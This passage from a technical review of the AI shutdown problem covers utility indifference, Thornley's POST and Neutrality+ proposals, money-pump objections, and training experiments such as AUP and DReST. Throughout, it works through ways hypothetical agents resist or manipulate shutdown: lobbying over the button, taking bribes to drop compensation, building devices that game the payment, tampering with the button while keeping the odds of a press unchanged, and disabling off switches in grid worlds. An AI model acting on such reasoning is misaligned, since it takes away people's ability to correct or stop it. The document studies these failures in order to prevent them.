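Giving the two cases fixed weights doesn't solve this. Arbital considers an agent that always acts as if the chance of a button press were 25%. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if this commitment had reduced the chance of a collision to 25%.

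Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent should reason about counterfactuals instead. *Causal indifference*, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, does this by choosing the course of action that maximizes:

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" means the agent imagines something outside its control deciding whether anyone presses the button. The coin has the same chance of landing heads with or without the arm, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm. The formula has no penalty term either, so it doesn't compensate the agent for a bad shutdown. In the machinery example, keeping the stop function scores 10 + 0 = 10, while leaving it out scores 11 − 1,000 = −989.

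Ignoring real connections between the button and the rest of the world may cause its own problems. According to Arbital, a related proposal by Chris Olah and Taylor might lead an agent to treat the actual world as very unlikely or even impossible.

### When the payment is wrong

All of this assumes that the agent calculates the right compensating reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an earlier paper by Carey, examines a simple version that gives the agent the reward it would expect from the state where the button works. Suppose the agent would expect 6 from that state but 10 if it took a route that avoids the button. A compensating reward of 6 would still leave it with a reason to avoid the button. Carey calls this version brittle and suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

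The formula of Soares and colleagues uses an expectation conditional on the button not being pressed. If the agent is certain that someone will press it, that condition has probability zero and the expectation is undefined. This happens routinely in Holtman's simulated factory, where the agent can predict the press exactly. When the simulator replaces the undefined values with zero, the agent goes back to lobbying.

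Holtman's version instead calculates the compensating reward when the button is pressed, by comparing the reward an agent could get from then on under the normal reward function with what it could get under the shutdown one. This also removes the reason to build the arm. If a bet doubles a timestep's production when won and eliminates it when lost, an agent using the older formula accepts even a 30% chance of winning, while Holtman's agent accepts only if the chance is at least 50%. Holtman's agent is still indifferent to whether the bet comes with an arm that presses the button, so, again, whether it avoids the arm depends on how doing so affects its reward.

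### What Carey and Everitt prove

Carey and Everitt ask when indifference would meet their standard of shutdown instructability, which covers timely requests and harmless shutdown as well as obedience. In their model, the agent acts once before a person decides whether to request shutdown and once afterwards. They prove that utility indifference gives a weak version of this standard under four conditions:

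1. If the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can on the assumption that no request will come, the person will still request shutdown whenever it is needed.
2. The agent will still be able to obey such a request.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that the person requests shutdown and some chance that the person doesn't.
4. Shutdown does the person no harm on average.

The result is weak because it covers only requests that have some chance of occurring. An agent could satisfy it and still ignore a request it had considered impossible.

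Causal indifference meets the full standard with fewer assumptions. It doesn't need the third condition, and the second is much easier to meet because only some course of action must allow the agent to obey, not necessarily the best one for its normal goal. An agent that prepares for shutdown will choose a course that keeps obedience possible. The proof must still assume that this course is harmless to interrupt and leaves the person able to make the right request. Causal indifference therefore solves the problem of the machinery, but neither method solves the problem of the manipulated user, as the manipulation example shows.

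Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, timely requests and harmless shutdown as constraints on the agent. If any course of action satisfies the constraints, the algorithm will find one. But the agent needs to know what is good for the person to apply the constraints, and a designer who could specify that could have the agent pursue it directly.

### Holtman's attempt to meet every demand

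Holtman claims to meet all five conditions set by Soares and colleagues and adds a sixth, that the agent must maintain the sensors and equipment it needs for shutdown. In the simulations, the compensation stops the factory agent from lobbying, however much lobbying power it has. To protect equipment, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 in any state where an agent following the shutdown reward function couldn't achieve a minimum score. The factory agent then gives up the one car needed to keep electric production possible.

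The same penalty makes the agent build a second petrol line with a stop function, where compensation alone left it indifferent. The penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward function counts finished cars. For such cases, Holtman relies on the expectation that capable agents will want subagents they can redirect. This is a prediction about what will be useful to the agent, so it gives less assurance than a proof.

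The proofs cover two of the conditions, shutting down after a press and pursuing the normal goal before it. For the conditions against preventing and causing a press, Holtman relies on the physical measures described above. The proofs also assume that the agent can keep its reward function intact and will choose to. In one simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes its own compensation. The agent accepts a bribe of six cars and then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars.

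Holtman found another way to exploit the payment. The formula subtracts what an agent following only the shutdown reward function could earn, so the real agent gains if that imaginary agent does badly. The real agent can build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects the shutdown reward function. The device never activates, because the real agent has a different reward function, but it increases the payment. The agent then lobbies for an earlier button press to collect the payment sooner. Holtman fixes this with a revised formula, but reports a later finding that an agent meeting all six conditions may still lobby for other reasons.

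### From one press to many timesteps

Someone could press a real agent's shutdown button at any timestep. Soares and colleagues note that the formula then needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations that could precede a press. Suppose an agent can find 10 facts at each of three timesteps, and shutdown is worth nothing. If someone presses the button after the first timestep, the agent has 10 facts and needs a bonus worth 20 facts. After the second, it has 20 and needs a bonus worth 10. Its total is 30 either way, so it doesn't care when the press comes. Carey and Everitt similarly treat each timestep as a separate shutdown problem, in which everything the agent has already done counts as its first action.

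The payment must also change with the agent's prospects. Arbital reports an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein that Armstrong's original proposal can't handle such changes well. If the agent's utility function doesn't allow for future changes to the payment, the agent will disapprove of its later self using a different payment. If it does, the agent can expect a larger payment whenever it makes shutdown go worse, as in the machinery example.

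Some simple learning systems avoid this dilemma because they don't anticipate interruptions. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau studied Q-learning, a method that values each state as if the agent will take the best action next. Forcing such an agent to stop for a while doesn't teach it to avoid the places where people stop it. As Arbital points out, a more general agent probably would anticipate interruptions.

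Correct compensation for every possible button press still leaves the agent with a reason to keep its battery charged. If the battery will fail after the first timestep, the agent will give up almost 20 facts to recharge. If a designer extended the compensation to every way the agent's run might end, the agent wouldn't give up even one fact to recharge, because its total would be 29 if it recharged and 30, including compensation, if it let the battery die. If the compensation also covered switching itself off, the agent would be indifferent between finding all 30 facts and stopping before it had found any.

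## Neutrality about trajectory length and Completeness

Compensating an agent for every way its run could end also removes its reason to work. Thornley instead proposes an agent that tries to do well in whatever time it has but doesn't care how much time that is.

### Why POST breaks Completeness

Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent often prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length.

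An agent has preferential gaps if it prefers some lives to others of the same length but has no preference between lives of different lengths. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can have a short life with 3 clips, a long life with 4 or a long life with 5. It prefers the long life with 5 clips to the long life with 4, but it has no preference between the short life and either long one. If it were indifferent between the short life and the long life with 4 clips, it would prefer the long life with 5 clips to the short life. It has no such preference, so it has a preferential gap between the short life and the long life with 4 clips, which violates Completeness.

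A POST-agent's gaps are also unusually wide. The customer with no preference between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips would choose pistachio if the shop added raisins to the mint. But a POST-agent will never prefer a long trajectory to a short one, or vice versa, no matter how many paperclips are added to or removed from either.

These gaps keep the Second Theorem from applying. If the fact-discovering agent had complete preferences, it could lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of short and long trajectories. With POST, it lacks a preference in all 36, but it can still prefer more facts to fewer when two trajectories are equally long. It can therefore make finer distinctions between results without gaining any preference about when it shuts down.

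The Third Theorem also doesn't apply to POST-agents. Its proof assumes that the agent either has a preference between ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ or is indifferent between them, but a POST-agent has a preferential gap between them. For the same reason, the earlier example of a patient agent giving up 50 facts to avoid shutdown doesn't apply either. A POST-agent can still be very patient, because Patience compares only trajectories of equal length.

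None of this yet shows that a POST-agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Thornley argues for that separately, in several steps.

### From trajectories to lotteries

POST covers only trajectories that the agent regards as certain. This leads to the objection that a POST-agent would sometimes resist shutdown. If resisting were certain to give a long trajectory and allowing shutdown a short one, the agent would have no preference between them and would choose at random.

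Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Resisting shutdown might give it a 99% chance of a long trajectory and a 1% chance of a short one, while allowing shutdown would reverse these odds, so both lengths are possible either way. Thornley calls two lotteries *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities differ.

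The argument that competent agents face only same-length lotteries relies on how they learn. An agent that updates by conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. If it thought that some action made a certain trajectory length impossible, no evidence it saw after taking that action could change its mind. It might even accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length occurred and gain nothing otherwise.

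This reply assumes that the agent never treats a remote possibility as impossible. A trained agent might do so, for example by assuming that a disabled off switch can never work again. It would then compare lotteries with different sets of lengths, and it might disable the switch at random.

The next step extends POST to lotteries. *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries*, or POSL, means that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Designers could train for this directly, but Thornley also derives it from POST and three further conditions:

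- *Negative Dominance.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y.
- *Acyclicity.* The agent's preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Non-Arbitrariness.* If the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it also has a preference in the clearest cases. That is, it prefers one lottery to another if the trajectory it gets is better in nearly every state of the world and worse in none.

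If two lotteries share no trajectory lengths, POST rules out a preference between any trajectory of one and any trajectory of the other. Negative Dominance then rules out a preference between the lotteries.

Partial overlap is harder to analyze. In the table below, the three states of the world are equally likely, and each entry gives the money earned and the length of the agent's life. Suppose two of the three states count as "nearly every" state.

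| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each lottery earns more than the one below it in two states and differs from it in length in the third, and F compares with A in the same way. If the agent had any preference between partly overlapping lotteries, Non-Arbitrariness would make it prefer A to B, B to C, and so on through F to A. Acyclicity rules this out, so the agent can have no such preference. If "nearly every" means more than two-thirds of the states, a larger table gives the same result.

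Non-Arbitrariness is the most questionable of the three conditions, since an agent could have a few scattered preferences without having them in the clearest cases. But the next step of the argument doesn't depend on this condition, because it uses only lotteries with no trajectory lengths in common.

### From POSL to Neutrality

Thornley adds a condition called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, or ILPACS. Suppose an ice cream shop lets you spin a wheel for a free ice cream, and you have no preference between any of the flavors. For a dollar, the server will tilt the wheel towards a flavor you choose. You would keep your dollar, because you don't prefer that flavor to the others.

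For the exact version, divide lottery X into parts X₁ to Xₙ and lottery Y into parts Y₁ to Yₙ, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. ILPACS says that the agent prefers X to Y if:

- it lacks a preference between any two parts of X;
- it weakly prefers each part of X to the matching part of Y;
- it prefers at least one part of X to the matching part of Y.

For an indifferent agent that maximizes expected utility, ILPACS follows from arithmetic. All the parts of X have the same value, no part of Y is worth more than that, and at least one is worth less, so Y is worth less on average. For an agent with preferential gaps, the parts of X have no common value to compare with, so ILPACS is an additional assumption.

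Thornley offers two more arguments for it. Suppose that on Mondays you can choose a flavor or spin the wheel. On Tuesdays you must spin, but you can bribe the server. If you would pay the bribe on Tuesday, it would be strange to spin the wheel on Monday, when you could pick your favorite for free.

The other argument is that training will discourage such payments. If an agent sent for coffee bribes the barista to hand it a particular one of two identical cups, it wastes the user's money, so training will probably remove the habit. This argument assumes that the user doesn't care which outcome occurs, but users often care how long an agent runs because they want it to finish its work. Training on ordinary tasks could therefore reward an agent for paying a little to stay on.

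POSL and ILPACS together imply *Neutrality*, which roughly means that the agent never accepts a worse outcome just to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, if the agent weakly prefers a lottery X to a same-length lottery Y given each possible length, and strictly prefers X given at least one of them, it will always choose X over Y.

We can prove this by dividing each lottery by length, so that X₁ is what the agent gets from X if its life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what it gets at the next length, and so on. The parts of X all have different lengths, so POSL implies that the agent lacks a preference between any two of them. The agent also weakly prefers every part of X to the matching part of Y, and strictly prefers at least one part of X to its match. These are the conditions of ILPACS, so the agent prefers X to Y.

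### The paperclip case

POST doesn't require good goals, so Thornley tests it on an agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut this agent down. If it allows them to, it makes 1 paperclip at the first timestep. Resisting uses up the resources needed for that clip, so it makes none. If it is still running at the second timestep, it makes 2 clips then, whether or not it resisted.

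| Action | Chance of a short life | Clips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Clips in a long life | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

Allowing shutdown yields an expected 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips, and resisting yields an expected 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips will therefore resist.

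A neutral agent compares the actions at each trajectory length separately. In a short trajectory, allowing shutdown gives it 1 clip and resisting gives it 0. In a long trajectory, allowing shutdown gives it 3 and resisting gives it 2. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent always allows it.

The neutral agent would allow shutdown however much the second timestep was worth. If it were worth a million clips, allowing shutdown would have an expected total of about 100,001 clips and resisting 900,000, but resisting would still give the agent one clip fewer at each trajectory length. If designers instead penalize tampering, they have to raise the penalty weight as the task becomes more valuable.

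### Maximality and the cost of resisting

Neutrality covers choices between two lotteries, but an agent usually has more than two options. Thornley therefore adds *Maximality*, under which the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the lotteries that remain.

The last condition, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* or ReSIC, describes the agent's situation. It holds if, for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it such that:

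- the two are same-length lotteries;
- the agent weakly prefers allowing, given each possible length;
- the agent prefers allowing, given at least one possible length.

Neutrality implies that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent prefers some way of allowing it. By Maximality, the agent will not choose a lottery when it prefers another one on offer, so it never resists shutdown when ReSIC holds. By the same reasoning, it never seeks shutdown when seeking it is costly.

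Thornley expects ReSIC to hold almost always, because resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its goal. Exceptions include a factory that happens to block the shutdown button.

The argument needs ReSIC. In the shutdown-influencing state of the First Theorem, the agent loses nothing by interfering with the button. Prevent, Leave and Cause all give it the same prospects at each length and differ only in how likely each length is. The agent therefore has no preference among them, and under Maximality it chooses at random. If it chose each with equal probability, it would choose Prevent a third of the time. It wouldn't count as shutdown-averse, but the button might still not work when people pressed it. Compensated agents have the same weakness. If Prevent and Cause each left the neutral agent with one fewer paperclip at every length,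 it would always choose Leave.

### Planning ahead with Neutrality+

A neutral agent, as described so far, might be safe but useless. In Thornley's example *Exploit or Invest*, an agent prefers more money in its user's bank account when two lives are equally long. Exploit earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, while Invest earns nothing at the first and $3 at the second. Both options carry a 1% chance of shutdown before the second timestep.

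In a short trajectory, Exploit earns $1 and Invest earns nothing. In a long trajectory, Invest earns $3 and Exploit earns $1. Neither option is at least as good as the other at both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and the agent could let chance decide how much money the user gets.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*, for same-length lotteries with a finite number of possible lengths. The agent always chooses the lottery with the higher total:

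Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ)

Here uₗ(Xₗ) is the expected utility of lottery X given that the agent's life has length l. A neutral+ agent simply adds these terms, whereas an ordinary expected utility maximizer would first multiply each one by the probability of that length. Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the neutral+ agent invests.

The formula needs a way to compare utilities across lengths. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among lotteries of any single length meet the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness. This gives a utility scale for each length but doesn't connect the scales. To connect them, Thornley uses a *Ramsey Yardstick*, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Consider two lotteries:

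- *Early* gives an even chance of a short life with $1 and a long life with nothing.
- *Late* gives an even chance of a short life with nothing and a long life with $1.

If designers train the agent to be indifferent between Early and Late, an extra dollar counts equally in short and long trajectories. They could also choose another exchange rate, and the agent will still choose Invest as long as a dollar in a long trajectory counts for more than half as much as a dollar in a short one.

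The proof of Neutrality+ combines the yardstick with Neutrality. Using the numbers from Exploit or Invest, it runs as follows:

1. Take a lottery with an even chance of a short life with nothing and a long life with $2.50. Invest is equally good in a short life and better in a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers Invest.
2. Move $1.20 from the long life to the short one, leaving $1.20 in the short life and $1.30 in the long one. By the yardstick, the agent is indifferent to this change.
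3. The new lottery is better than Exploit at both lengths, because Exploit gives $1 at each. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the new lottery.
4. By Transitivity, the agent prefers Invest to Exploit.

Thornley says that a neutral+ agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. A person with that certainty about death would still save for the future but wouldn't try to live longer. The agent can know that it could change the odds of being shut down at a given time and not act on that knowledge, so it doesn't need any false beliefs.

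Ignoring the odds can be wasteful, however. If the chance of early shutdown in Exploit or Invest rose to 99%, Exploit would still earn $1 on average and Invest would earn only 3 cents, but the agent would still choose Invest. Designers can make the agent give more weight to short trajectories, but they set that weight during training, and the real odds may change from task to task.

### Which conditions of the First Theorem survive

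A POST-agent can keep Option Set Independence, Backward Induction, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and Transitivity. Unlike a compensated agent's preferences, its preferences don't depend on what else is available. It can look ahead, and it doesn't need to dislike tampering for its own sake.

An agent that satisfies POSL avoids the First Theorem's conclusion because it lacks the preference that the theorem requires. In a shutdown-influencing state, pressing the button shuts the agent down at once, so every life in P (the lottery it expects if someone presses the button) is shorter than every life in U (the lottery it expects if nobody does). By POSL, the agent therefore has no preference between P and U. The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent would rarely lack this preference, but only if the agent's preferences satisfy Completeness.

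A neutral+ agent can satisfy the remaining two conditions, Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, in this setting, but not for all lotteries. Suppose X gives a 90% chance of a short life with nothing and a 10% chance of a long life with $2, while Y gives a 10% chance of a short life with $2 and a 90% chance of a long life with nothing. The agent scores each at 2, so it is indifferent between them. With an even chance of X or Y, it expects only 20 cents at each length, for a score of 0.4. With a 90% chance of X and a 10% chance of Y, the score is about 1.02. The agent therefore cares how a lottery divides probability between X and Y even though it is indifferent between the two, which violates both conditions.

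Thornley's 2025 paper also uses the name Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries for a different condition. The 2024 condition concerns moving probability from one lottery to another. The 2025 condition concerns replacing one lottery with another inside a larger one. If X and Y give each length the same probability, the agent is indifferent between them if and only if it is also indifferent between these two mixtures:

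- X with probability p and otherwise Z
- Y with probability p and otherwise Z

When there are more than two possible lengths, the proof of Neutrality+ uses this condition to move utility between two of them without changing the others.

As worded, the 2025 condition conflicts with Neutrality+. Suppose Early and Late are each mixed half and half with a guaranteed short life that earns nothing. Early's mixture then averages 33 cents in a short life and nothing in a long one, while Late's gives nothing in a short life and $1 in a long one. The 2025 condition implies that the agent is indifferent between the mixtures, but Neutrality+ implies that it prefers Late's. The conflict looks repairable, because the proof only needs cases where Z has no lengths in common with X and Y, and the two conditions agree in those cases.

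### Has dominance reasoning gone wrong?

A neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so is better at every trajectory length, even though its choice affects which length it gets. This kind of reasoning can lead people to make bad decisions. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your parked car. You'll wish you had kept the $10 whether you return to find the windshield intact or smashed. But you should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

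Suppose a new windshield costs $300 and paying $10 reduces the risk of damage from 90% to 10%. The expected cost is then $40 for paying and $270 for refusing, so refusing is a mistake. The paperclip agent seems to make the same mistake when it accepts an expected 1.2 clips instead of 1.8.

Thornley replies that the cases differ in what the chooser prefers. You would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than pay nothing and have a smashed one, so it makes sense to pay for a better chance of the first outcome. A POST-agent has no preference between a long life with 2 clips and a short life with 1, so it has no reason to give up a clip to make the long life more likely.

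This defends the agent's consistency, but it doesn't make its choices good for anyone else. A user who wants as many paperclips as possible would get 0.6 fewer on average. Thornley accepts such losses to get an agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of choices that can leave an agent with something worse than it could have had without giving anything up. Suppose a POST-agent could have a long life with 5 clips but is offered a short life with 3. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. If someone then offers a long life with 4 clips, it might accept that too, and end up with 4 clips in a long life when it could have had 5. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid it.

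Thornley's answer is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent decides in advance never to end up with the 4-clip life when the 5-clip life is available. It can accept the short life as long as it then refuses the next swap. Johan Gustafsson and other philosophers consider resolute choice irrational, because it makes an agent's preference between two options depend on what happened earlier. Thornley only needs designers to be able to train an agent to behave this way.

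Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a more formal defense, in response to John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strategies that are worse by their own standards. Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that no other such plan would have beaten at an earlier stage. In the example above, the agent would refuse the 4-clip life after giving up the 5-clip one. Petersen proves that agents following this rule avoid money pumps, including those that allow a loss without forcing one, even when the agents are uncertain about what will happen.

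### Do incomplete preferences tend to become complete?

An agent that avoids money pumps by sticking to its earlier plans could start to behave as if its preferences were complete, a drawback that Petersen calls *trammelling*.

Petersen argues that choosing a plan doesn't create a preference. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't show that it preferred the hay. The argument needs an addition to cover options the agent hadn't thought of when it made its plan, since these can restrict its later choices. Petersen proves that this restriction has a limit when chance events play no part. If the options are divided into classes so that the agent can compare options only within a class, it will always still choose arbitrarily between at least as many options as there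 are classes. A POST-agent has one class for each trajectory length.

In the discussion below Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that this doesn't address what people care about for shutdown, which is what the agent does to the button, whatever other plans it would have accepted at the start. An agent might arbitrarily choose a plan that leads to a press, or one that doesn't, and then stop people from changing the outcome. Petersen agrees that Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't by itself make an agent shutdownable, and relies on Thornley's further conditions for that.

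Wentworth's own essay, *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, describes a more specific danger. An agent might tamper with the button in both directions while keeping the overall chance of a press the same. Suppose a paperclip agent has a 50% chance of a short life with 3 clips, a 40% chance of a long life with 4 and a 10% chance of a long life with 10. It commits itself to two policies:

- In some cases where it is heading for the 4-clip life, with a total probability of 30%, it will cause a press and have the short life instead.
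- In some cases where it is heading for the short life, also with a total probability of 30%, it will prevent the press and have the 10-clip life instead.

The agent still has a 50% chance of a short life, but its chance of the 10-clip life rises to 40% and its chance of the 4-clip life falls to 10%. The number of clips it expects in a long life rises from 5.2 to 8.8. The agent is better off by its own standards, but people can no longer decide when to press the button.

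In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Thornley argues that trammelling can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse preferences the agent already has, so an agent that already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it will keep that preference. This is a good answer for cases like the paperclip case, where resisting is worse at every trajectory length.

It doesn't cover Wentworth's trade. If the agent gives up no clips to make the trade, short trajectories stay as they were and long ones improve, so Neutrality itself requires the trade. If the agent has to give up 1 clip at each length, it still makes the trade, which scores 7.8 + 2 = 9.8 under Neutrality+, compared with 5.2 + 3 = 8.2 for leaving the button alone. The agent would leave the button alone only if the trade took more than 1.8 clips at each length.

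Thornley's 2025 paper calls this behavior "managing the news" and concedes that neutral agents will sometimes do it. Its main reply is that the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, for example by building a robot that will resist on its behalf. Without such a commitment, the agent won't use resources to prevent a press once it learns which life it is heading for. Binding itself also takes resources, and the method that takes the fewest will probably be easy for people to notice. These are reasonable predictions about what agents will be able to do, but they don't follow from POST.

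The pressure to complete preferences may matter less than this dispute suggests. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ ranks every pair of same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths, and Thornley expects a deployed agent to face only same-length lotteries. Its preferences among its actual options would then be complete, so a money pump would have no gaps to exploit. The gaps are useful in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the odds of different lengths.

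But a neutral agent violates another standard axiom, *Independence*, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one the agent prefers. Thornley gives this example:

- X gives an 80% chance of a short life worth 1 and a 20% chance of a long life worth 6.
- Y gives a 20% chance of a short life worth 1 and an 80% chance of a long life worth 5.
- Z is a long life worth 1 for certain.

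The agent prefers X to Y, because they are equal in a short life and X is better in a long one. If each option instead comes with an even chance of getting Z, a long life is worth about 1.8 on average with X and 2.8 with Y, so the agent prefers Y. This reversal violates Independence, and there are money pumps for agents that violate Independence too. An agent might therefore change its preferences so that it always favors Y, and it would then resist shutdown whenever resisting gave it Y and allowing shutdown gave it X. Thornley replies that changing its own preferences would be difficult for the agent and use up resources, that people could make it harder and more resource-intensive, and that a neutral agent would use the method that took the fewest resources even if people were likely to notice.

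## What training experiments show

The arguments so far depend on developers being able to give an agent the preferences each design calls for. Several groups have tested whether training produces these preferences, mostly with small agents in simple worlds. Some tests measure whether an agent disables its off switch, while others measure how randomly it chooses between short and long lives, or whether it stops when someone asks.

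### An off switch in a grid world

In 2019, Turner tested AUP, which penalizes changes in what an agent can do, in five small grid worlds. One of them, *Correction*, has an off switch. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends early unless it disables the switch within the first two timesteps. The agent can therefore earn the reward only by disabling the switch, and the right outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and earn nothing.

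Turner compared seven agents. The AUP agents had 30 auxiliary goals with random rewards and a penalty weight of 0.67.

| Agent | How its penalty works | Leaves the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No penalty | No |
| AUP | Compares acting now with doing nothing now, and counts gains and losses | Yes |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with never having acted | Yes |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the start of the episode | No |
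| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses | No |
| Model-free AUP | Doesn't simulate several steps ahead | No |
| Relative reachability | Counts only losses, compared with never having acted | No |

As the argument for penalizing gains predicts, the two agents that count only losses disabled the switch.

The starting-state and model-free agents left the switch alone only when the penalty weight was above 1. A model-free agent never finishes its task at those weights, so no weight could make it both accept shutdown and finish its task.

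Inaction AUP passed *Correction*, but this is an easy case for it. The inaction baseline fails when an agent causes an accident and people then decide to switch the agent off, whereas in *Correction* the shutdown is coming whatever the agent has done. The grid also has only one way to tamper and no person to deceive, so it doesn't test whether AUP would discourage less obvious kinds of tampering.

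### Penalties in larger worlds

Turner later tried AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, but along the way it can wreck fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

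This time, Turner used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress the agent's view of the game into one number, and the agent was penalized for changing how much of that number it could collect. Turner compared this agent with one trained without the penalty, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

On the easiest task, the AUP agents caused 72% fewer side effects than the PPO agents. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, they caused 61% fewer and earned 11% more reward. They caused only a quarter fewer when the task was to remove red cells. On a task with more green cells, they caused 37% fewer but earned less reward than the PPO agents. When Turner raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

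The SafeLife results suggest that AUP can work in a complex world without a carefully chosen list of goals, though Turner scored the agents in the same worlds they had trained in. The results aren't evidence about shutdown, because SafeLife has no off switch.

### Power-seeking in language models

Recent work on language models often measures power-seeking by what a model says it would do. *DISCO* (2025) uses questions such as whether the model would accept a seat in the United States Senate. One sample answer is to accept the seat to gain influence, and another is to decline because it would be too much power. Researchers use such pairs to find a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity that they can strengthen or weaken to change its answers. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a second model scores each answer from 0 to 10 for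 willingness to acquire, keep or expand power, even for good ends.

These scores measure stated willingness, while AUP concerns ability. A model that turns down a Senate seat in conversation could still collect passwords it doesn't need when it works as an agent.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) studies agents in text-based games. A prompt encouraging good behavior reduced ethical violations without much loss of points. It made little difference to how much power the agent used, since the power scores of the agent's four versions ranged only from about 97 to 101.

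Other researchers measure *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens. This is closer to Turner's definition of power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) links the two by showing that, under certain assumptions, an agent with high empowerment must also be able to collect a certain amount of reward on average across many goals. A developer could in principle subtract an estimate of empowerment from an agent's reward.

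*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment. The paper also cites an earlier finding that a language model's own empowerment is highly correlated with how well it performs tasks. If so, penalizing an agent's empowerment would probably make it worse at those tasks.

### Compensation and interruptible learning

There is little experimental work on compensating an agent for shutdown, apart from simulations such as Holtman's car factory. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists three proposals for shutdownable agents that have experimental support, and utility indifference isn't one of them. The three are POST, safely interruptible learning (which relies on algorithms such as Q-learning that don't anticipate interruptions), and a method that trains agents to act as if they could reject shutdown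 requests without giving anything up, but to accept the requests once made.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jan Leike and others tested interruptible learning. An agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed people to shut it down, but an agent trained with A2C, which adjusts the agent's behavior directly, learned to resist. Thornley and colleagues point out that the interruptible approach doesn't work with algorithms like A2C. Even where it works, it only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, and the agent might still learn the wrong lesson.

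### Rewarding an agent for varying its lifespan

Thornley and colleagues train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row and can't remember its earlier runs. In each run it can collect coins, and it can step on a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c is:

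reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- λ is a constant between 0 and 1. It has nothing to do with the penalty weight in AUP.
- N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this trajectory length in the series.
- i is the number of the current run, and k is the number of available lengths. (i − 1)/k is therefore how often the agent would have chosen this length so far if it had divided its runs evenly.
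- m is the most the agent could collect in a life of this length. Dividing by m makes the best short life and the best long life equally rewarding.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent chose a long life in its first two runs. In the third run, a long life earns 0.9 times the usual reward and a short one earns 1.11 times. If the agent always chose long lives, the multiplier for a long life would fall to about 0.2 by the 32nd run.

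An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent without that memory will choose each length with equal probability, and collect as much as possible in the time it has, if it maximizes its expected DReST reward over a series of at least two runs.

DReST is also easy to apply correctly. Developers can see how long a run lasted, but they must recognize every form of resistance to train an agent not to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues hope that such a simple rule will carry over to new situations more reliably than a complicated one.

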